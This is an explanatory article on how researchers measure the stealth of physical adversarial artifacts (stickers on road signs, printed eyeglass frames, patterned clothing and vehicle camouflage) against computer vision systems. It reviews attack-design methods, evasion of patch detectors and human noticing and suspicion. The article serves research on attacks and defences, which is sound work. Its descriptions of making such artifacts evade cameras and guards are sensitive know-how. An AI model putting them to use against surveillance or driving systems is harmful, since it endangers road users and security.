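# How the Stealth of Physical Adversarial Objects Is Measured

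## What are physical adversarial artifacts, and why are they usually visible?

A physical adversarial artifact is a real object, marking or surface pattern designed to make a computer vision system err. Examples include stickers for road signs, printed eyeglass frames, patterned shirts and a painted toy turtle. Researchers have built them since about 2016, mostly to learn whether weaknesses they had found in image-recognition software would still matter when an attacker could reach the software only through a camera. They often do. But most artifacts are in plain sight, so the danger they pose depends partly on whether people nearby notice them. For example, a shirt that hides its wearer from a surveillance camera is less useful to a burglar if it attracts a guard's attention.

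In a well-known example from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a colourful printed sticker to the table and took the picture again, the network labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence. A person looking at the second photograph sees a banana, a notebook and an odd sticker. Researchers call this kind of artifact an adversarial patch. It is confined to one region, but the attacker can change the pattern within that region without limit.

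### Classifiers and detectors

VGG16 is an image classifier. It takes a whole picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, and the most likely label is its answer. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as right. Brown and colleagues believe the network therefore learns to pick out the most salient item, and that their patch exploits this by being far more salient to the network than any real object.

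Most practical systems need an object detector, which searches a picture for objects, draws a box around each and labels what is inside. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that a road-sign classifier has little use except as part of a detector, because a car's camera seldom delivers a picture that consists mostly of sign. Detectors are also harder to fool than classifiers. Faster R-CNN, a common design of those years, first proposes many candidate regions and then classifies each one. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) explain in *ShapeShifter* that a single stop sign can fall inside several proposed regions of different sizes and shapes, and the attacker has to cause a misclassification in all of them. The detector also places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern may appear shifted or rescaled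 within them.

In October 2017, Lu and his co-authors wrote that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fools a detector. Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled two standard detectors and made physical versions of their examples, though this required large changes.

### A change too small to see

Adversarial examples started out as files. A digital colour picture stores three numbers for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. An attacker who knows the network's inner workings can compute, for every one of those numbers, whether a slight increase would push the network towards the right answer or away from it, and then nudge each number in the harmful direction. Put formally, the attacker looks for a change δ to the picture x that solves

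maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the network, y the right label and L a measure of the network's error. The term ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number, so the bound ε caps them all. With ε = 8/255, no value may move by more than 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range.

Changes this small are enough because a picture holds so many values, about 150,000 at 224 by 224 pixels. Each unit in the network adds up many inputs, so small changes that push in the same direction accumulate. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) digitally altered photographs of faces and fooled face-recognition networks in every attempt, with an average change of 1.7 steps per pixel.

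In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) mostly used bounds of 16 steps or fewer, reasoning that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. In digital work, the bound thus served as a proxy for invisibility to people.

### From the file to the camera

An attacker can rarely edit a camera's digital images directly, because that would require hacking into the camera system, according to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026). It is more practical to change the object in front of the camera. The attacker's pattern then has to be printed, seen from a distance in whatever light there is, and captured by a sensor and processed by software before it reaches the network. Some of the pattern is lost at each stage.

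Printers can reproduce only part of the colour range, and even those colours come out somewhat wrong. Sharif and colleagues printed and scanned a pattern and measured an average error of 22.9 steps per pixel, about thirteen times the 1.7-step change that had been enough in the digital image. An error that large obscures such a faint change. For their physical tests, they therefore steered the patterns towards printable colours. They also favoured smooth areas, since cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately. Smoothing makes a pattern coarser, with blotches instead of the fine grain of a digital attack.

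Distance also weakens fine patterns, because a sign twice as far away covers a quarter as many camera pixels, and detail finer than a pixel averages out. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs on A4 sheets and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which would correspond to a few metres for a full-sized sign. With one fine-grained attack, the YOLO detector found the altered signs 45% as often as clean ones at 0.5 metres and 96% as often at 1.5 metres. A coarser pattern, computed against a traffic-sign classifier, became more effective with distance, as detection relative to clean signs fell from 70% to 23%. That second comparison used only 30 signs, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

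Fine patterns also depend on exact alignment. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) includes a picture of a cat that a classifier labels as a desktop computer. When the picture is enlarged by 0.2%, the classifier's top label returns to "tabby cat".

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) note in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that a digital attack can change every pixel, including the background, but someone altering a road sign cannot change the scenery behind it. With fewer pixels available, the attacker has to change each one more or alter a larger area. When Sharif and colleagues tested printed eyeglass frames that covered about 6% of the image, one of three wearers could not escape recognition by one network. Frames covering 10% worked in 80% of the photographs, "at the cost of decreased inconspicuousness".

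To survive all this, a pattern must stand out from the printing error and spread over several camera pixels at the longest working distance. It also needs enough contrast to make up for its small area. People at a similar distance can usually see such a pattern too. Eykholt and colleagues describe "physical limits on how imperceptible perturbations can be", which depend on the camera because a change it cannot register cannot fool the network that processes its images.

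### From printed photographs to whole garments

Kurakin and colleagues made the first systematic test of how well adversarial changes survive printing and photographing. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone held roughly straight in normal indoor light, used software to crop out the pictures, and ran a classifier on them. They compared three ways of computing the change. The "fast" method changes every pixel value once, by the maximum allowed amount. The two iterative methods take many small steps and produce finer patterns, and the second of them targets the label with the lowest predicted probability. The table gives the share of successful digital attacks that printing and photographing undid, on randomly chosen pictures.

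| Bound (steps of 255) | Fast | Basic iterative | Least-likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 72% | 82% |
| 4 | 47% | 52% | 90% |
| 8 | 33% | 52% | 86% |
| 16 | 13% | 40% | 72% |

Finer patterns survived less well, and within each method the patterns with the largest bound survived best. In separate tests, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80 to 90% of the iterative ones. Still, the classifier correctly identified only 36% of photographed pictures altered by the strongest fast attack, compared with 80% of clean ones, even though Kurakin and colleagues had done nothing to help their patterns survive.

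Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did help them. Their method, expectation over transformation, computes a pattern that works on average over a whole range of simulated viewing conditions:

maximise E[ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original and x′ the altered version, t is a randomly drawn condition (a rotation, a distance, a change of light, some camera noise), E is the average over those draws, d measures how different the two versions look, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the attack. When a turtle was 3D-printed with a surface computed this way, a classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, and a turtle in two.

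Robustness of this kind makes an adversarial change easier to see. Athalye and colleagues state that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change, and their averages are consistent with this. The change per pixel was about a hundred times greater for simulated solid objects that had to work from any side than for flat pictures that had to withstand only modest turning and scaling, though the ratio is rough because the objects and settings differed. The same pattern is visible in OpenAI's cat pictures. In their October paper, Lu and his co-authors judged that most people would miss the blurring in a picture that fooled a classifier at many sizes. The picture that also withstood rotation had obvious flaws, and they thought few people would take it for an untouched photograph.

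Brown and colleagues kept the averaging but dropped the bound for their main patch. They wanted one sticker that would work in any scene, at any position and over a range of sizes, and they reasoned that an attacker may not care about being seen where no person checks each input. Chen and colleagues call their altered stop signs "overt". They also tried a fainter version, which made Faster R-CNN detect a person in 13% of views, compared with 87% for the bolder one.

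Averaging over conditions remains standard. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes its use for clothing, with added simulation of how cloth stretches and folds. Because a patch covers only a small part of the body, as *AdvTiles* (2026) notes, designers have spread patterns over entire garments to keep them working from several sides. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) lists stealthiness and robustness as the main concerns of recent patch research. Progress on stealthiness has been uneven, and *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) reports that patches still "often appear visually conspicuous".

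Physical adversarial artifacts do not have to be visible. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) used a real printer and camera while computing the perturbation. In each round they printed the current image, photographed it, measured the network's error on the photograph, and adjusted the file as if printing and photographing had altered nothing. After twelve rounds, with the perturbation limited to only 4/255, the classifier got none of six printed images right, compared with five of six clean ones. It got three right when the perturbation was computed without feedback from the printer and camera.

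That result is striking, but it comes from a controlled setting with six flat pictures, one printer, one phone, and software to straighten and crop each photograph. Xu and colleagues leave robustness to changing surroundings for later work. They tested faint patches only in a driving simulator, where patches with a bound of 8/255 cut a detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects, from 43% to 4%. An attacker who can't test with the victim's camera, or who needs the artifact to work from across a street, will probably still need a more visible one.

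### What would a pixel bound mean on a real object?

A bound such as 8/255 limits how much each pixel value can differ between two versions of a picture, but there is no obvious pair to compare for a sticker on a table. Xu and colleagues applied their bound to the file they sent to the printer, which then added errors larger than the bound. Athalye and colleagues measured the difference on simulated views of the object, because the distance between two surface textures does not show how different the objects look. They still report that some of their results were imperceptible and others noticeable. A bystander, such as a driver or a guard, also sees the object directly and from a different position than the camera, perhaps for only a second.

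Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what bothers people. Chen and colleagues found that limiting the overall distance from a real stop sign did not keep their signs recognisable, since people are more sensitive to colour changes on lighter areas. They therefore altered only the red and left the white lettering alone. They also show photographs of ordinary stop signs with graffiti, stickers or lettering in another language, which differ greatly from the standard sign but which hardly anyone would misread. People also walk past an ordinary poster on a bare wall, though it changes a camera's picture by far more than 8 steps per value.

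Once a change is large enough to see, its size in pixels is a poor guide to how people will react to it. Brown and colleagues suggest that people who notice their patch may regard it as a form of art. Chen and colleagues expect that a person would probably notice their signs, and that a trained person might even guess their purpose. Neither team tested these guesses on people, which leaves open how to find out whether an artifact in full view would go unremarked.

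## What does it mean for a visible artifact to be stealthy?

Researchers use the word "stealthy" for artifacts that people fail to see, for artifacts that people see and ignore, and for many cases in between. For example, people may notice an odd sticker but take it for art, unaware that someone is using it to attack a camera. In *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) wrote that there was no universal notion of what makes an adversarial example unsuspicious. They did establish that changes too faint to perceive are only one kind of unsuspicious change.

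The stealth of a visible artifact involves five separate questions. Can people see it if they look for it? Do they notice it when they are busy with something else? Does it look like it belongs there? Does it make people suspect interference? Does anyone act on that suspicion?

Published definitions and tests often merge these. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), defines stealthiness as how imperceptible a change is to people, a standard that almost no sticker or garment could meet. For *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people judged whether images were "natural and realistic", and the paper reports the share of yes answers as a "stealthiness" score: 81% for its own disguised patterns and 19% for an ordinary adversarial patch. The study did not ask participants whether they suspected anything. *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), which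 computes camouflage for vehicles, treats escaping attention and avoiding suspicion as a single aim. Its camouflage may not even escape attention. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Li, Zhang and colleagues tracked the gaze of 126 people looking at simulated cars and found that they looked at this camouflage in much the same way as at other attacks.

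Other studies test only whether people can see a change. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted digital images into "perturbed" and "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images when pixel values could change by at most 16 steps out of 255, and 27% when the limit was 8. Unlike a passer-by, the participants knew that some images were altered and were looking for them.

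### From noticing to acting

Noticing, suspecting and acting happen in that order, so their probabilities form a chain:

P(action) = P(notice) × P(suspect given notice) × P(act given suspicion)

Each probability after the first applies only to people who completed the previous step. Visibility isn't a term in the formula, but it limits P(notice), which is zero if nobody could find the artifact even by searching. Naturalness isn't a term either, because it is a property of the artifact in its setting rather than something an observer does. It can lower the chance of noticing, the chance of suspicion, or both.

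Psychologists have long used a similar chain to explain why witnesses fail to help in emergencies. In Bibb Latané and John Darley's bystander model, which *Empowering bystanders* applies to bullying in universities, a witness must notice that something is happening, interpret it as a problem, feel responsible, choose a response and carry it out. A witness can stop at any step. The last three steps make up P(act given suspicion).

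One group falls outside the formula. A road worker may peel a sticker off a sign simply because signs should be clean. That ends the attack as surely as an alarm would, so for anything that someone maintains, the full chance of removal includes a second term:

P(notice) × P(no suspicion given notice) × P(removal given no suspicion)

What people notice depends heavily on what they are doing. In *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop* (Simons and Schlosser, 2017), 100 police trainees and 75 experienced officers approached a parked car to deal with a driver who had run a stop sign. A handgun lay in full view on the passenger side of the dashboard, but 58% of the trainees and 33% of the officers did not notice it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible while attending to something else. According to *Inattentional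 blindness in medicine*, radiologists can easily miss a guidewire left inside a patient when they are looking for something else, even though it is obvious when they search the image for it.

It is less clear how much an object stands out merely because it doesn't belong. In *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements*, viewers looked at out-of-place objects only slightly sooner than fitting ones, after about five fixations instead of six. *The Changing Landscape*, a review, reports mixed results from decades of such experiments. In one, a computer printer on a kitchen stove did not attract people's first glances. If the same holds for artifacts, a natural appearance may help an attacker more by giving people an innocent explanation for what they notice than by keeping them from noticing it.

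Suspicion depends on which explanations an observer knows. Someone who has never heard of adversarial patches is unlikely to suspect one. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, allowed for this by asking 127 people whether they knew the term "adversarial example" before having them rate how altered each digital picture seemed. Tong and colleagues instead estimated suspiciousness with DeepGaze II, a program that predicts where people will look in a picture. They reasoned that visible changes to the part that draws the eye will arouse more suspicion. That is plausible, but a prediction of where people will look is more direct evidence of what they will notice than of what they will find suspicious.

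Even people who notice something alarming may do nothing. Simons and Schlosser recount an experiment in which participants jogged behind a researcher and counted how often he touched his hat, while three people staged a beating beside the path. The beating went unnoticed by 65% of the joggers at night and 44% in daylight, and none of those who saw it stopped to help. The fight posed no risk to them and did not interfere with their task, whereas an officer who spots a gun has to respond at once. Someone who sees an odd pattern on another person's car is closer to the joggers' situation. Even where reporting matters a great deal, Pearce, Bouhana and colleagues (2020), in *Encouraging public reporting of suspicious behaviour on rail networks*, found surprisingly little research on what leads people to report their suspicions or keep quiet.

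### Four hard cases

*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes typical patches as chaotic and brightly coloured, and its examples include some on T-shirts. Such a shirt is easy to notice, but it may not arouse suspicion because shops sell many garish shirts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of the people nearby notice the shirt, 1% of those suspect a trick, and 30% of those who suspect a trick act on it. The chance that a given person nearby acts is then 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.3, or about 3 in 1,000.

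Now suppose a trained inspector checks a road sign that has a faint mark on it. Drivers never see the mark, and the inspector finds it only 40% of the time. But she knows what such marks are for, so she becomes suspicious in 90% of those cases and reports 95% of her suspicions. Multiplying these rates gives about a 1 in 3 chance that she reports the mark. Although the mark is far harder to see than the shirt, it is more than a hundred times as likely to lead to action with this observer.

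A realistic picture of a flower stuck on a stop sign can look natural as an image but out of place on the sign. Participants in the user study for *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) rated patches from 1 to 7 for naturalness, which the researchers defined as "how authentic the image appears". A good photograph of a flower would score well on that scale. Li and colleagues found that the match between picture and object also matters. Three of the attacks they tested used patterns based on a bird, a cartoon character and a smiling face. Using a cat instead raised the naturalness ratings of the painted cars by 5 to 8%, and a further test supported their hunch that people were responding to how the picture related to the vehicle. A driver who notices the flower on the stop sign will probably assume it's a prank, and a road worker may remove it without suspecting an attack.

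It is harder to say whether a sticker that looks like graffiti is stealthy. Eykholt and colleagues called their road-sign stickers "visible, but inconspicuous", arguing in part that people are used to vandalised signs. But someone who sees graffiti still thinks that a person has tampered with the sign, and suspects vandalism. The disguise makes people less likely to think of an attack on cars, though on a well-kept street it may make them more likely to have the sign cleaned. A study that measures suspicion should therefore specify whether it means suspicion of mischief in general or of interference with a vision system.

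### Can people still read the sign?

Stealth is also different from preserved meaning, which is whether people still read the sign or recognise the object correctly. A stop sign covered in stickers can be conspicuous and still legible. Researchers sometimes treat stealth and preserved meaning as the same. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), for example, states that large changes destroy the content of an image and that people therefore notice the attack easily.

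In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguished attacks that must preserve some content from attacks that must merely look like a real input to a person. Their example of the first kind is someone who illegally streams a boxing match and alters the video to get past copyright-detection software. Viewers can see that the picture is oddly cropped but don't mind because they can still follow the fight, so the streamer has to preserve the content but doesn't need to hide the changes from them.

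An alteration can also escape notice while changing what people think a sign says. In 2020 the security company McAfee reported that about two inches of black tape, extending the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, made a camera system in 2016 Teslas read 85. McAfee called the tape hardly suspicious "even to a trained eye" and said that many who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it. Mobileye, which made the camera system, replied that the tape could also lead human drivers to read 85, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. Both may be right. If people read 85 and suspect nothing, the tape is very stealthy, but the camera has made the same mistake that people make. Researchers testing the sign on drivers would have to ask what number they saw as well as whether anything looked wrong.

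Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked about both in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their DiffSign artifacts are meant to look like logos or street art to people, while a car's software classifies them as road signs. Preserved meaning here requires that people do not see a sign. They showed 121 people images from several methods and asked whether each image contained a real sign of the given type and whether it was likely to appear in daily life.

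| Image | Taken for a real sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| Older method, without it | 26% | 18% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

The version with the word "STOP" scored highest on plausibility. But most people thought it was a stop sign, so a car that stops for it classifies it as they did. Asking only about daily life would therefore have ranked the methods in the wrong order for the attacker's purpose. Ma and colleagues call the daily-life answers "stealthiness", though a "no" means only that an image seemed unlikely, and 59% of the answers for DiffSign were not "yes".

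### Hiding from people and hiding from software

Some defenders run a patch detector, a separate program that looks for adversarial patterns in the camera's images. An artifact can evade this program but alarm people, or be caught by it without alarming anyone.

*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) notes that existing patches were visible to people and easy for software to detect. A simple classifier, trained on 500 altered and 500 clean pictures, told the two apart with 90% accuracy. But detectors learn from examples, so a new pattern can defeat them while remaining obvious to any human. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that most of an earlier team's detectors were ineffective outside their training conditions. A conspicuous patch's success also depends on the defence, ranging from 0% to 47% across six defences in tests reported in *IAP* (2025).

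DiffSign shows that software can detect an artifact that looks plausible to people. ContraNet, a program that checks whether an image's apparent meaning matches the features the classifier relies on, caught the DiffSign images without lettering. It missed those with lettering, even though people could not necessarily read the letters. Programs that search for patch-like regions did worse. With NAPGuard running, the attack still worked 83% of the time. NutNet reduced this to 44%, but the car's software then found only 4% of genuine signs. Ma and colleagues attribute these results to the naturalness of their images, which gives such programs little to distinguish an artifact from an ordinary sign. Artifacts that escape people's notice may often escape detection by software too, but a score for one doesn't measure the other.

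The two can also interact. If a detector's alert sends a guard to check a particular camera, the guard is now searching, which sharply raises P(notice).

### The same artifact before different observers

*SoK* (2024), which formalises the terms of this field, represents the judge as a "distinguisher", a function D that takes an image and returns 0 or 1. This rightly makes stealth relative to whoever is judging. But D depends only on the image, whereas Gilmer and colleagues point out that people's ability to tell an altered picture from the original also depends on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to look. Each factor in the chain should therefore be labelled with the artifact, the setting and the observer. For example, P(notice) for a sticker is hard to interpret without knowing where the sticker is and who is passing.

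Viewing conditions can even change which of two artifacts looks more natural. In the ratings that Li and colleagues collected, a camouflage called UPC looked more natural overall than one called AdvCam, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from some angles. Changing only the viewing conditions raised naturalness by up to 35%. If a paper reports only one photograph, either camouflage could therefore appear more natural, depending on where the photograph was taken.

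A passing driver has only a second or two to notice an artifact, while also steering. Harms and Brookhuis (2016), in *Dynamic traffic management on a familiar road*, raised the speed limit on a simulated road that participants had come to know, and only 42% were aware of the increase. In *Do familiarity and expectations change perception*, drivers did glance at a sign that had changed to tell them to give way, but only two of 12 showed any response. Drivers may be even less attentive when an artifact targets a driver-assistance system, since *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* notes that drivers of partly automated cars spend less time looking at the road. A driver who does become suspicious can't easily do anything except take over the steering or phone someone later. However, many drivers pass a sign, and any one of them might report it.

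A guard at a gate stands a few metres away, is looking for trouble and can stop people on the spot, so P(act given suspicion) is high. Gilmer and colleagues imagine people on a banned list trying to get past face-recognition cameras while guards, who don't know who is on the list, make sure that every face is uncovered. To get past the guards, a disguise only has to look like a real, mostly uncovered face, so a good prosthetic would work better than strange glasses. Without guards, the attackers could wear anything. A review, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), therefore recommends that researchers report how realistic the garment or other carrier is and how well the attack works over time.

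Guards get bored, though, and attacks are rare. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) describes a simulated luggage-screening experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

Näsholm and colleagues studied people watching security footage. They asked 84 infantry soldiers with monitoring experience and 87 civilians to report anything suspicious as it happened. While a quarrel and an apparent drug deal unfolded in an alley, a woman walked into the background for nine seconds and looked straight into the camera. In one version she left a parcel on the ground, and in another she was dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder. Among the viewers shown each version, 55% missed the parcel scene and 79% missed the pirate, and experience did not help. A strange shirt is more like the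 pirate than the parcel, since few operators think of clothing as a threat.

Yet when the researchers told 20 other people to look for the woman, all 20 saw her. An investigator reviewing footage after a burglary is in a similar position. She knows that something happened, can pause and replay the video, and has a reason to ask why the software never flagged a man who is plainly on the screen. She could easily find the shirt odd, even though the operator didn't notice it. By then the burglar has gone, and her suspicion can only help the police find him or stop the shirt from working again.

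## How do papers justify calling an artifact natural or inconspicuous?

Most researchers who call an artifact natural or inconspicuous argue from its design and do not test how people react to it. For their study of painted cars, Li and colleagues surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that stressed how natural or stealthy the attack looked to people. Eleven of the 20 offered no experiment to support the claim. Five tested it on people, but they used very different methods and often ignored how far the artifacts fell short of ordinary images.

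The count covers only papers chosen by one team and ends in early 2023. Practice has varied since then. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which disguises an attack as damage to a road sign, includes ratings from 32 people, and the DiffSign team questioned 121. Papers on infrared attacks tend to cite the limits of human eyesight instead.

One reason for skipping the test may be the lack of an agreed method. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that the field has no common procedure for evaluating physical attacks of any kind. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, stealth is hard to quantify, and studies with participants are useful but subjective. Such studies also take more time and money than including a photograph.

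There is reason to be cautious about untested claims of stealth, though they may be true. *Hide and Seek* (2022) ran 20 published attacks on image-recognition systems and asked people to pick out the altered images. Based on more than 1,500 responses, it concluded that most of the attacks "are not really stealthy to human eyes". The participants were looking for alterations, which a passer-by would not be, but many of the attacks' designers had evidently misjudged what people can see.

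### Familiar disguises

Often the only evidence is a photograph, which leaves readers to judge for themselves. Eykholt and colleagues show a stop sign with real graffiti on it, "something that most humans would not think is suspicious", beside one with their stickers. They write that the stickers mimic graffiti and thus "hide in the human psyche", and that such patterns could endanger self-driving cars "without arousing suspicion in human operators".

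The argument is that graffiti is common on road signs, people ignore it, and the stickers look like graffiti, so people will ignore the stickers too. The photographs lend some support to the claims that graffiti is common and that the stickers look like it. The claims that people ignore graffiti and will ignore the stickers are predictions about people, but the experiments tested only classifiers. Eykholt and colleagues photographed signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and filmed them from a car moving at up to 20 mph. One set of black and white stickers made a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 stationary tests and in 85% of the sampled video frames. Graffiti-style stickers based on the words "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded in 10 of the 15 stationary tests. These results are good evidence that the stickers fool the classifier, but they don't show whether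 a driver would find the stickers odd.

The placement of the stickers also weakens the comparison with graffiti. The team first computed a pattern for the whole sign, used it to find the areas where the classifier was most vulnerable, and put the stickers there. Vandals do not choose spots this way, so the stickers may have the style of graffiti but sit in places where graffiti seldom does. Perhaps no driver would care, but one photograph is not enough to tell.

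Someone reading a paper is a poor substitute for a driver. She knows that one of the signs is an attack and can study it for as long as she likes, so she is more likely than a driver to notice the stickers. But she sees only the view that the researchers selected, and she reads about graffiti in the caption before she can think of any other explanation, which makes the stickers seem stealthier than they would be on the street. She cannot tell from the photograph which effect is larger.

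Claims of resemblance are fairly easy to test. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* showed participants the images in random order without revealing which method had produced each one. The artificially worn signs received ratings close to those of real signs. The participants were judging pictures and thinking about naturalness, but their ratings still support the third step in the argument far better than a pair of photographs does.

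### Ordinary objects with unusual surfaces

Sharif and colleagues wanted their printed eyeglass frames to be inconspicuous, which they define to mean that people at the scene and people watching the camera feed "should not notice that an attack is taking place". The change may be visible as long as it seems natural. They consider this important because such an attack would survive a quick investigation, and the attacker could plausibly blame the system's failure on chance.

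"Accessorize to a Crime" calls its adversarial glasses inconspicuous mainly because people commonly wear glasses. The researchers chose a shape similar to what the eyewear trade calls "geek" frames, and it took up about as much of the face image as the real frames they checked. This is a reasonable argument about the frames' shape and size. A guard would not stop someone for wearing glasses, and a wearer who was stopped could easily explain them. But the argument does not extend to the pattern, which can look very odd even on an ordinary pair of glasses. The researchers computed it to fool a face-recognition network, printed it on glossy photo paper, and stuck it to the front of real frames.

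Sharif and colleagues wrote that inconspicuousness is subjective and that "the only way to measure it adequately would include performing human-subject studies". Three of them wore the eyeglass frames in front of a camera, but they did not ask anyone else what the frames looked like. They left that to future work and believed that their results "strongly suggest" that unnoticeable attacks are possible. The results do show that a small printed area can be enough to fool the network, which such an attack requires, but they do not show whether people would notice the frames. Their later eyeglass experiments, reported in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), did use participants.

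Restricting an artifact's size leaves less of it to notice, but a small artifact can still be glaring. The total amount of change can be an even more misleading measure. In a purely digital experiment, Sharif and colleagues altered 20 photographs so that a standard face-detection program would find no face. Altering only the face took an average change of about 16 steps per pixel, summed over the three colour values. When they added accessories to the pictures before making the alterations, the average fell to 3, which they counted as a gain in plausible deniability. The accessories were glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses, eye black and a winter hat, and the lower figure leaves them out even though a guard would see them first.

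Many designers also add a term that favours smooth patterns. Sharif and colleagues used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(r) = Σ √[(r(i,j) − r(i+1,j))² + (r(i,j) − r(i,j+1))²]

Here r(i,j) is the value of the pattern in row i and column j. The total is low for a pattern with gradual changes of colour and high for one that looks like television static. The computer searches for a pattern that fools the network while trying to keep this total low. The reasoning is that real objects consist mostly of smooth patches, so a smooth pattern will look more like one. Smooth patterns are also easier for a camera to capture, so the term would be useful even if no person ever saw the artifact.

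Smoothness and naturalness are different properties. A plain fluorescent orange square has a total variation of zero, while gravel, leaves and tweed all score high. It is also unclear how much smoothness would be enough. The designer has to choose a weight for the smoothness term, and Sharif and colleagues chose 0.15 without using observers' reactions. They chose it because it worked well in their attacks and the computation was too slow for a broad search.

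The same term, total variation, appears in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), which uses it to prevent noisy images and doesn't claim naturalness. The paper presents a brightly patterned board, about 40 cm square, that a person holds in front of the body to avoid detection. In tests on photographs of pedestrians, the best pattern cut the share of people who would trigger an alarm from 100% to 26%. A board with random noise cut it only to 87%, so the effect came mostly from the computed pattern and not from covering part of the body.

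When Thys and colleagues describe their board as hiding a person, they mean hiding them from the detection software. They call the board a "cloaking device", write that intruders could "sneak around undetected", and hope to design a T-shirt that makes its wearer "virtually invisible for automatic surveillance cameras". Anyone standing nearby would see a person carrying a colourful board at chest height. The paper therefore doesn't belong among those that make unsupported claims of naturalness, though later writers could easily make it look like one by quoting "invisible" without the rest of the sentence.

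### Patterns that stay close to real pictures

A more ambitious approach is to start from an ordinary picture and allow only limited changes to it. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, did this to make patterns that "look natural to human observers". Theirs is the UPC camouflage that Li and colleagues later tested on simulated cars. At each step of the computation, they update the pattern and then pull it back towards the picture:

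new pattern = Proj(old pattern + update, I, ε)

I is a natural image, such as a photograph of an animal, and Proj resets any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its value in I. Digital attacks use the same pixel bound, but here it keeps the pattern close to a picture that was not in the scene before. If ε is small, the pattern will look very much like the original picture, but it will appear on someone's trousers.

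Huang and colleagues put their adversarial patterns on clothing and accessories, where people are used to seeing prints. The most effective version covered eight areas, which they chose based on the parts of a person that detectors rely on most. It reduced one detector's success rate at finding a standing person in virtual scenes from 98% to 7%. When the person wore unaltered natural pictures instead, the rate was 96%.

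That second condition is a benign control, a harmless comparison that shows how much of the effect comes from the adversarial change. Huang and colleagues also tested people in plain clothes, and in army camouflage with a pilot's cap and snow goggles. Showing all four outfits to observers would have been a strong test of their claim. If people found the natural and adversarial pictures equally ordinary, the alteration would be harmless to stealth, and if they found both odd, the problem would be wearing eight pictures at once. But Huang and colleagues used the comparison to measure detectors, and their volunteers wore the outfits rather than judging them.

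They made a similar prediction about two real cars, writing that people would regard the pattern as "car paintings". A detector recognised the patterned cars in only 24% of 120 photographs. Li and colleagues later had people rate the naturalness of simulated cars on a five-point scale. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93, and the highest-scoring of five attacks, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. Three of the other four attacks, including UPC, came from papers that had presented them as natural or unobtrusive.

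This is evidence against Huang and colleagues' prediction but doesn't refute it, because Li and colleagues had to substitute similar pictures for the original ones and painted cars in a simulator. Even the unaltered cars scored more than a point below the maximum, possibly because simulated scenes look artificial, but the attacks scored well below the unaltered cars under the same conditions. In their survey, Li and colleagues also found 11 papers that relied on close imitation of a natural image. They objected that it was unclear whether imitating just any natural image would make an attack look natural.

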